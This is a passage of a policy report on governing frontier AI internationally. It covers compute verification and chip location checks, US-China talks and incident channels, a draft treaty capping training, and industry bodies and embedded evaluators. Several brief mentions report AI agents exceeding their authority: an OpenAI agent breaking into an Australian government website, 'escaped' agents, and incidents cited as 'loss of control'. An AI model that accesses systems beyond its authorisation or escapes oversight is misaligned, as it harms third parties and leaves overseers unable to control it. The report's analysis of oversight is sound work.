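3. The inspector picks a few intervals at random, repeats the training from one saved copy to the next, and checks that the results match.

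As with chips, picking intervals at random lets the inspector repeat a small part of the run and still have a good chance of catching a false record. Chips round numbers in slightly different ways, so the results won't match exactly, and a cheat could try to pass off a false record as a rounding difference. Developers also don't want inspectors to take away their data and weights, so one proposal is to repeat the training on neutral computers that both sides trust.

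Even perfect records of a declared training run can't rule out that the developer trained another model on other chips. An inspector could look for undeclared data centres by their electricity use and heat, but couldn't tell from these whether the chips were training AI or, say, running a climate simulation.

### How ready the methods are

Ansari rates each method's readiness from published research, while Avellar and Grunewald rate how effective several of them would be for export controls.

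| Method | What it helps establish | Readiness (Ansari) | Effectiveness (Avellar and Grunewald) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' usage records | Who uses the chips, and how much | Usable now | Medium, if someone audits them |
| Customer identification | Who uses the chips | Near-term | Medium |
| On-site inspection | Where the chips are | Usable now | High |
| Signal delay | Where the chips are | Near-term | High |
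| Signed reports | Whether a chip is genuine and unaltered | Near-term, but needs research to resist a government | Not rated |
| Confidential computing | What the chips computed | Needs research | Not rated |
| Training records | What the chips computed | Needs research | Not rated |

The high rating for signal delay seems generous, because no one has yet tested the method against a determined cheat. But a smuggler with a large data centre would have to fake the location of thousands of chips at once, and the method can be useful even if it only makes smuggling more expensive.

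*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines twenty ways of governing models while people use them. Fifteen already have some commercial technology behind them, but none is adequate against a capable government that runs the model itself. A regulator can therefore learn a lot about how chips are used from an honest cloud company in Johor, but very little from a hostile one.

### Location checks in Congress and at Nvidia

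The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to make exporters verify where advanced chips are. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable.

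Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that the company could track its chips. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) notes that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Nvidia's conduct has since made the industry's objection hard to sustain. On 30 November it announced that companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", would have to install its Fleet Intelligence service. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the service covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites, but has announced no penalties for customers that refuse.

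Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing unnamed sources, that by 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to put the Chip Security Act into the annual defence bill. The Act had not yet become law. The same package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and contains provisions on remote access.

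The Chip Security Act's effect will depend on which checks the Commerce Department accepts. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) allowed periodic inspections, certificates from American companies or signal-delay checks. Eastland describes the later version as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring. A certificate's reliability depends on the company that signs it, and an exporter that can choose will probably prefer the cheapest and least intrusive method.

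The Senate has also passed a bill that would give whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines that result from their reports, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. This seems a good use of money, because building and labelling hundreds of fake servers takes many people, and any of them could report it.

### Is computing power the best point of control?

Supporters of controlling compute point out that large data centres are hard to hide, that suppliers can refuse to sell chips and that officials can count operations. Ideas, data and published weights are much harder to control in these ways. Computing power is also concentrated. Gomes cites Epoch AI's estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing power and China about 15%.

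Critics reply that developers need less and less computing power to train a model of a given ability. If the amount falls by two-thirds each year, matching a model that once took 10^25 FLOP would take a ninth as much after two years. At the US threshold for remote access, training it would take about six weeks instead of more than a year. Controls can still keep a rival behind the frontier, because developers with more chips benefit from the same improvements, but they are much less effective at keeping a particular dangerous ability out of reach permanently.

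Distillation also weakens controls on training. A developer can train a large model that it never sells and use it to teach a smaller one that falls below a legal threshold. A law that covers internal models would address this. If the larger model belongs to someone else, checking the chips of the developer copying it won't help much, and the model's owner has to notice the unusual number of prompts.

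Extra computation when a model is used is mainly a problem for laws based on training FLOP. *Beyond Training* suggests that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might match one trained with 10^26 if it can reason for longer or make many attempts. This computation still needs chips, and the US rule on remote access is based on a data centre's capacity, so it limits large-scale use as well as training. The rule doesn't stop a criminal from running a downloaded model on one server.

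Training across many sites makes it harder to find a large run by looking for a large building. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, and in one case the sites exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. Kimi K3 has 280 times as many parameters, and it is unclear whether the technique can keep pace with the largest models. Spreading out the work doesn't reduce the number of chips needed, so a register of chips would still be useful.

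Non-American chips are a problem for controls on both training and use. US law can require Nvidia to add a location check, but it has far less influence over Huawei. Export controls currently limit how many chips Huawei can make, but that limit may not last. Ansari's survey of hardware cites an estimate that a reliable operation counter built into the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work had started in 2026, the counter would be in wide use between about 2031 and 2034. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a faster option of sealing existing chips in a tamper-proof case with a separate secure processor, which might take two to three years.

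Controlling compute therefore seems the best available way to regulate the training and large-scale use of frontier models, at least for the next few years. It works poorly for small models, fine-tuning and individual crimes, which use too little computation to stand out.

### Objections from host countries

Privacy critics compare location checks to the Clipper chip, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. The Clipper chip was an encryption chip that the US government wanted telephones to use in the 1990s. Officials would have held spare keys, and the government abandoned the plan after strong opposition. The comparison is too harsh for a signal-delay test, which reveals only a rough location. It fits better when a government wants to know what each customer computes, and better still when it wants to see individual prompts.

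Engineers can reduce what a location check reveals. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design in which the chip measures its own distance from the server and reports only that it is in an allowed area. In another method, neighbouring chips confirm that they are still together, so an operator would have to move all of them to avoid detection.

Neither method changes who decides which areas are allowed. If the American government decides, a hospital in Kuala Lumpur depends on that government to keep using chips it has already bought. The Chip Security Act would not require a remote off switch, but Foster plans a bill for 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify their licences before connecting. The sudden loss of Fable 5 in June gives foreign buyers good reason to worry about such a requirement. Some researchers suggest that several governments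 should have to agree before anyone can switch off a chip, but nobody has worked out the details.

For now, the US mostly works through the seller, which avoids the problem of sending its own officials. Nvidia can make inspections a condition of sale, and a customer in Malaysia that wants more chips will probably agree. The Malaysian government may still object if American officials learn more about its data centres than it knows.

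Suspicion of tracking can also hurt sales. In July 2025, while American lawmakers were promoting location checks, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had any back door, but Chinese officials later discouraged companies from buying the H20.

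## Agreements between states

American law can make Nvidia check on its customers in Malaysia, but it can do little about a Chinese developer that trains a model in China on Huawei's chips and publishes the weights. Only the Chinese government can stop that developer, so a foreign government would have to persuade or pressure Beijing to do it. States have made several agreements about AI, but most are loose and none limits how large a model anyone may train.

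### Which problems need more than one state

International agreements are slow and costly, and many AI problems don't need one. Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, list four factors that give states a reason to cooperate:

- **Harm across borders.** An OpenAI agent running for an American company broke into an Australian government website.
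- **Regulatory arbitrage.** Companies can move an activity to a country with laxer rules.
- **Uneven capacity.** Some governments lack the staff or information to regulate, as when Malaysia's trade ministry didn't know which Chinese companies used its data centres.
- **Interoperability.** Rules that don't fit together cost companies money. The EU's stricter duties start at 10^25 FLOP and South Korea's at 10^26.

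They applied these factors to nine policy areas. They found strong benefits from international oversight of compute providers, but lower or mixed benefits for the distribution of chips. For models, the benefits were strong for evaluations, incident monitoring and risk management, and weaker for reducing bias. Benefits were also lower or mixed for data privacy and the origin of training data, but strong for labelling content to show its origin.

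The conclusion about chips seems odd, given how much effort the US puts into controlling them. A plausible explanation is that a few countries control the supply and can act without a wider agreement, as the US did in November 2026. That would change if Huawei began to export chips in large numbers.

The four factors describe what states could gain by cooperating, but they don't measure rivalry. The US and China would both benefit from hearing about an escaped agent. But each would also like a stronger model than the other, which gives it a reason not to disclose how its own models fail.

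### Forms of agreement

The table runs roughly from the lightest form to the heaviest.

| Form | What it could help with | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shared testing methods | Developers' norms on testing, and warning of what open-weight models can do | Whether anyone acts on the results |
| Mutual recognition of audits | Developers' norms on outside checks | Published weights and rented compute |
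| Incident hotlines | The norm of disclosing incidents | Incidents that no government hears about |
| Council of Europe convention | Public bodies' use of any model, including open-weight ones | Frontier training and compute abroad |
| UN panel and dialogue | Shared evidence on all three gaps | Any duty to act on it |
| Clubs of states that control chips | Compute abroad | Chips from outside the club, and weights already published |
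| Treaty capping training runs | Compute abroad and future open-weight models | Models already published, and small ones |

Testing is probably the easiest thing for states to share. In November 2024 nine countries and the EU set up a network of government AI institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China is not a member. In one joint exercise, members tested two open-weight models in ten languages and found that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in languages other than English. A small country can use such results without building its own laboratory. But in the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, almost none of the bodies that evaluate AI has any power to act on its findings.

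Governments could also accept one another's audits. EU and American regulators have done this since 2019 for factories that make most human medicines, so one inspection can serve both. The US Food and Drug Administration first had to assess the inspectors of every EU member state, which took years. No such agreement appears to exist for frontier AI, and there is little to recognise yet, since Illinois won't require audits until 2028. If the EU accepted an Illinois audit, companies would save money, but a developer with a lax framework could then pass in both jurisdictions.

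Governments commit to more when they promise to report accidents. In 1986 the Soviet Union did not publicly acknowledge the Chernobyl explosion for more than two days, and Swedish engineers detected the radiation first. Within five months states had adopted a convention that requires a government to notify others of a nuclear accident whose radiation could harm them. A similar rule for AI would support the norm of disclosing incidents, which still depends largely on companies' goodwill. But AI incidents may be harder than radiation for other countries to detect, since Australia learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI reported it.

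The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a binding convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It requires states to ensure that AI used by public authorities, or by companies acting for them, respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. States have more choice about how to handle other companies, and they don't have to apply the convention to national security. The convention could therefore protect someone whose benefits claim goes through a Chinese open-weight model, but it doesn't stop developers from training or publishing new models.

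The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular dialogue between governments in August 2025. The panel reports on evidence but may not prescribe policy, and it doesn't cover military AI. The US voted against appointing its members. The panel's work would be hard even without US opposition, because AI's effects are more difficult to measure and predict than climate change, according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*.

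States that supply chips can go much further because they can withhold them. In 2023 Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of advanced chipmaking machines after the US pressed them to join its controls. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a wider arrangement in which an international agency would check how well each state regulates frontier AI, and states without a certified system could not import advanced chips. Malaysia would have to pass the check to keep building data centres. The threat would have much less effect on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, or on China if its own chips become good enough.

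### The US-China dialogue

American and Chinese companies train nearly all frontier models, so an agreement that left out either country would miss much of the problem. When the two governments met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). In November 2024, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration then showed little interest in talks until Anthropic's Mythos alarmed both governments in the spring of 2026.

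In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and on a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost the same. The American text announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would next meet "by November 2026", while the Chinese text calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and puts the next meeting "in November 2026".

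The White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term SI, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Neither text defines what counts as an incident, which matters more than the name. InfoCom, a Greek technology site, noted that the White House also didn't say when the channel would start or what information the governments would share.

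VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes experts who suggest different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A breach like the one in Australia would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's.

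Triolo adds that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The United States is poorly prepared for this, because California's law sends reports to state officials and its definition of an incident may not cover the attack on Hugging Face. Washington could therefore have a direct line to Beijing but no information to share until a company volunteered it.

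On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange good practice for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange could strengthen testing norms in both countries. On 16 November the US issued its rule on remote access, which Bessent's department had helped to write, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

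Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major operations by itself. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives both Bessent's account and the Chinese one, in which Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI "under human control". The two accounts may describe the same conversation, but an oral understanding that only one side has described in detail is a weak commitment.

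TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The governments also don't appear to have published results from the dialogue or announced that the incident channel is working. The two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### A draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that thinks superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, published a draft treaty in November 2025. Its title is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The US and China would lead a coalition whose members apply these limits:

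- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, or use more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further.
- Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP is allowed under supervision.
- Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips must be in a declared and monitored site.

The cap is very low. It would have forbidden the largest K2 model, which took more than twice that much training. The limit on clusters is about a fiftieth of the US threshold for remote access. If 16 H100s run at 40% of their maximum speed, they do about 6.3 × 10^15 operations per second:

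10^24 ÷ (6.3 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 5 years

An unmonitored cluster would therefore take five years to reach the cap on new models, but only about six months to do 10^23 FLOP of further training on a downloaded model.

Inspectors would track chips from the factory, visit the declared sites and check what the chips compute there, although methods for checking the computations are still immature. The treaty would also ban some research into better training methods, because more efficient methods make any cap on FLOP less effective. That ban would be even harder to enforce, since a researcher can work on an idea on paper and with a few chips. The draft treaty relies partly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find such research.

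Members first respond to a breach with measures such as trade restrictions. If those fail, they may sabotage or destroy the data centres, even in a country that never joined. This gives the cap some force, but it could also start a war if members are wrong about what a building contains.

A treaty like this would close most of the gap in regulating computing power abroad. It would also prevent new open-weight models at the frontier, but it could not recall those already released, such as Kimi K3. It would shut down the main business of some of the world's most valuable companies, and its drafters concede that the political will doesn't exist. Trump has declared that the US opposes "any form of globalist regulation", as VOA reports, although some American developers have called for a coordinated slowdown.

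Any numerical limit also gives governments a reason to look for a way around it. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, gives an example from 1967, when the US and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviets then developed a missile that travelled along an orbital path but came down before completing a full circle, so it was never technically in orbit. They did not accept a ban on such missiles until 1979. A cap on training FLOP has a similar weakness, because a developer can get better answers from a permitted model by giving it more time to reason. A treaty with such a cap would need a way to revise it in much less than twelve years.

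### The comparison with nuclear inspection

Proposals for an AI treaty often borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material from power stations to bombs. Its inspectors keep accounts much as a warehouse does:

missing material = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock

If a site starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships 30, it should have 90 left. If inspectors find 82, 8 kilograms are missing, the amount the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb.

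The same calculation works for chips. Few factories can make advanced ones, each chip can carry a serial number, and a chip moved to another site will be missing from the original one. In some ways chips are easier to account for than plutonium, which can stick to the inside of pipes and leave inspectors unsure whether any has been stolen.

Comparing expected and actual stock cannot reveal whether a model's weights have been copied, because copying a file leaves the original in place. The closing stock would match what the inspector expects even if a thousand people had the file. An inspector can at most examine how a developer protects its weights and who has had access to them, and neither check is any use after the weights are published.

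Chips also have far more legitimate uses than weapons-grade uranium does. An inspector who finds highly enriched uranium in an unexpected place has good reason to be alarmed, but the same chips can train a frontier model, recommend videos or forecast the weather, so inspectors would have to do more than count chips. The IAEA missed Iraq's secret weapons programme in the 1980s because it mostly inspected sites Iraq had declared, and an AI inspectorate would have the same trouble with an undeclared data centre.

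Gomes argues for a body that would do a job like the IAEA's without copying its design. He wants checks built into the hardware so that people can still download and run open models. The IAEA comparison seems to suit hardware better than model weights, though this approach depends on checks that most chips don't have yet.

### Objections and replies

A government could sign a treaty and cheat. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspections, and ran an enormous secret weapons programme. To train a model with 10^26 FLOP in six months, a government would need about 16,000 H100s, again running at 40% of their maximum speed. The network in the Super Micro case allegedly moved nearly that many chips in a few weeks, so a state might well obtain enough. It would then have to power and staff a data centre for months without anyone talking or a foreign intelligence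 agency noticing. Supporters of a treaty can reasonably reply that inspections only have to catch a cheat before it gains a decisive lead. That is convincing for a small country but less so for China or the United States, which could hide one more data centre among hundreds.

The two governments also don't agree on how dangerous AI is. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as a trap. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is". However, the Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI* notes that leading American and Chinese researchers agree on several red lines, including AI that copies or improves itself without human control.

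States can also agree on something narrow without settling the larger question, as the US and China did on nuclear weapons in 2024. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument from Chatham House, a British think tank, that meaningful coordination will become possible only after an AI crisis that crosses borders. The events of 2026 fit this argument fairly well. Alarm about Mythos revived the talks, and the governments agreed on an incident channel two months after the attack on Hugging Face, though both the crisis and the agreement have been modest so far.

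Poorer states have reason to fear that others will write the rules without them. Eleven countries from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its convention, and none was African. An agreement based on computing power could be even more unequal. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins sort countries into three groups: those whose public clouds have chips suited to training, those with chips suited only to running models, and those with neither. By their count, which Gomes cites, only 30 countries had public cloud regions with AI chips. The US and China together had 49 such regions, and the rest of the world had 52.

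States that want others to accept limits usually offer something in return. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promised peaceful nuclear technology to states that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2024) consider an international body that would give more countries access to advanced AI. Kenya, for example, might accept inspections in exchange for chips and a vote on the rules. But members of the nuclear treaty have complained for decades that they didn't get what it promised, so Kenya would be wise to ask for the chips before accepting inspections.

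An agency that decides who may train a large model would have great power, and the states that control it could use it to hold back their rivals' companies while protecting their own. If the agency had to go to the UN Security Council to punish a breach, as the IAEA does, the US and China could each veto any action against themselves. Supporters reply that power over AI is already concentrated in two countries and a handful of companies, and that an agency with published rules would at least be accountable to more people.

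*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) finds that a single international body would have more political weight and avoid duplicated work, but could be slow and brittle. It might also stop states from choosing whichever forum suits them. For now, separate agreements on testing, incidents and chips seem more realistic, because states can start with any one of them and replace it if it fails. However, none of the bodies would have the authority to stop a training run.

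## Coordination by companies, auditors and hosting platforms

A company does not need a treaty to set conditions for customers in other countries, and it can stop dealing with any customer that breaks them. Nvidia, for example, does not need the Malaysian government's permission to stop supplying a data centre there.

Contracts can also be easier to enforce abroad than public law. Courts rarely collect a foreign government's fines, but more than 170 countries have joined a 1958 convention under which their courts enforce private arbitrators' decisions. If a developer and its customer agree to arbitration in London, the winner can usually collect an award in Singapore or São Paulo.

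But a private body has power only over people who want something from it, such as chips, membership or insurance.

### Industry bodies

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats from attackers and dangerous new abilities. For example, if one member discovers a jailbreak that works on several companies' models, it can warn the others privately.

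The exchanges are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much they achieve. Amazon's chief executive raised the Fable jailbreak with the government in June 2026, but it isn't public whether the Forum played any part.

Two members have published results from testing each other's models. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved at least as well as its own models, but it saw "concerning behavior" in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models were better at following the right instructions when instructions conflicted than at resisting jailbreaks, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Rivals have the skill and motive to find each other's faults, but all these models were already public, so no release depended on the results.

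### The two appeals of 2026

In 2026, staff at the leading American developers asked for coordination on the speed of development, which is much harder to achieve. "Pacing the Frontier", a staff letter published on 28 July, asks the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The letter does not ask for a slowdown now.

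akrolsmir (2026) captured a copy of the list that day with 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, and Willison later counted 1,324. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. That may help explain why the wording is so mild. In its own statement, OpenAI said only that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

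In the prisoner's dilemma of the Axios headline, each developer does better by continuing, regardless of what the other does, although both would prefer that both slowed down. The whalers had the same problem with limiting their catch. A mutual promise can solve it only if each side can check that the other is keeping it.

Amodei went further in a 12 September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", urging developers to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (quoted in Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination between companies on pace, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed only to having the outside evaluators.

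OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although his chief scientist had signed the July letter.

Supporting the call has required little of the companies so far. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That estimate covers a whole year, so it can't show whether Anthropic changed course after the essay. But Anthropic finished training another unreleased model in September or October.

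### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to work under tight restrictions. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post, as METR (2026) disclosed. After the attack on Hugging Face, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.)

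An embedded evaluator is supposed to stay for months, watch models being trained and talk to staff. After Amodei's essay, Altman promised that OpenAI's evaluators would also have "employee-like access".

Anthropic has largely kept its promise with one evaluator. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced that METR had begun to receive such access. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic's other evaluators have much less access. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing one chapter of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

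OpenAI's programme is more limited. On 16 November it named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* show that the terms differ considerably.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
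|---|---|---|---|
| Length | No end date announced | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models, training data and staff | A handful of models, selected tests and records |
| What the company can keep out of a report | Narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion | Non-public information, and all results on models used only internally |
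| What the evaluator can say about the limits | Whether it thinks a redaction is justified | How redactions affect its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. A critic in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says assessors also can't read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back.

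Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment. That seems right, since OpenAI presented the assessments as support for its commitments under the White House accord, which asked for much less than Altman had promised. OpenAI was also under legal pressure, as California sued it the same week, citing 80 incidents that the attorney general said showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

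Even an auditor with good access can produce a report that nobody else can check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also said this work was separate from the September pledge. His argument for the redactions is plausible, but without the redacted evidence, readers have to trust METR.

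Trust in outside evaluators depends partly on their financial ties to the companies they assess. METR takes no payment for risk assessments, although it accepts free access and computing from the companies. Anthropic pays another of its evaluators, Accenture, and has run a joint business group with it since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators has published an open letter against such ties. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its work looks a lot like contract work. That work may still make models safer, but it is a poor substitute for an independent check.

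Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison overstates the evaluators' independence, because a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. An AI evaluator can publish a warning or resign, but can't stop a training run. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants review to be mandatory, with a government agency that could block dangerous models much as the US aviation regulator can ground aircraft, according to The Decoder.

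Evaluators could still help with the prisoner's dilemma. If METR worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, it could tell each company whether the other had slowed down without revealing how either trains its models. Neither company appears to have asked for this, and METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers misbehaviour in one large training run, not the company's overall pace of development.

### Repositories and hosts

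Hugging Face's rules apply to users in every country. They forbid malicious software and sexual material involving children, among other things. Users can report a model, and the company can label it, restrict it or remove it. A developer can also "gate" its model, so people must log in, share their contact details and accept its terms before downloading. Some developers approve each request by hand.

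Removing material from one site works best when other large sites also refuse to host it. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image-generating models, banned models that imitate real people. No new law was necessary, because payment companies had pressured Civitai and it wanted to keep accepting cards. But users had already copied many of the models, and in July 404 Media reported that more than 5,000 of them were on Hugging Face.

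Labels have a different weakness. Chae and colleagues found that 75.2% of the 500 most popular models on Hugging Face had some safety-specific information, but the popular ones among them were no better documented than the rest. Many warnings were too vague to use, for instance that a model "may generate harmful content", with no word on how anyone had tested it. The researchers propose three changes:

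1. A standard "safety card" would state which models influenced this one, how its developer trained it to behave safely, and how it failed in tests.
2. Standard use policies would replace the different lists of forbidden uses that developers now write.
3. New licences would make those policies binding.

The third change matters because a use policy often has no legal force. The Apache and MIT licences let people use a model for anything, so a separate page that forbids some uses conflicts with the licence. Alibaba's Qwen has such a page, but its model cards don't mention it, and American courts are reluctant to bind people to terms they never saw. Putting the restrictions in the licence would solve this problem, but the licence might rest on copyright, and it isn't settled whether copyright protects weights.

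Hugging Face could require a safety card with every upload, which would reach Chinese developers who want users outside China. Developers could still lie on the cards or publish elsewhere. Requiring cards only for models with many downloads would spare hobbyists and still cover most use.

In September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to leave it open. Nvidia has little reason to make models harder to download, since open models help it sell chips. The purchase also complicates Anthropic's early talks with Hugging Face about evaluating Anthropic's models. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, but Nvidia agreed in 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

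### Insurers and standards bodies

An insurer can make a policy conditional on safety tests and charge careless customers more, wherever they operate. To do this, it needs to estimate how frequent and how large claims will be. Insurers have little data for making such estimates about frontier AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several insurers, including WR Berkley and Great American, had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI from some business policies.

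Insurance is more promising for ordinary failures, such as a customer service agent that promises refunds it shouldn't, than for catastrophes. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, has written a standard for AI agents and arranges insurance for companies that pass an audit against it. But no insurer could pay for a catastrophe, and the developer would probably go bankrupt long before it had paid its victims. Because a developer can't lose more than it owns, it has too little reason to pay for extra safety, and its premiums won't reflect any harm beyond that amount.

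Standards bodies write rules that customers can put in contracts. The International Organization for Standardization published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, in December 2023. A bank in Brazil can require a supplier in California to be certified under it, and Anthropic obtained certification in January 2025. The certificate covers a company's procedures, such as who is responsible for a risk, and does not limit what a model can do. A narrower standard, the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, may prove more useful for frontier models. It sets minimum conditions for outside assessments, and Transluce will use it to report the terms it worked under at OpenAI.

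### Antitrust law

Under competition law, an agreement among rival developers to slow down resembles an agreement to restrict supply, and a good motive may not make it lawful. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. Developers who jointly delayed their models could expect a court to reject a safety defence too.

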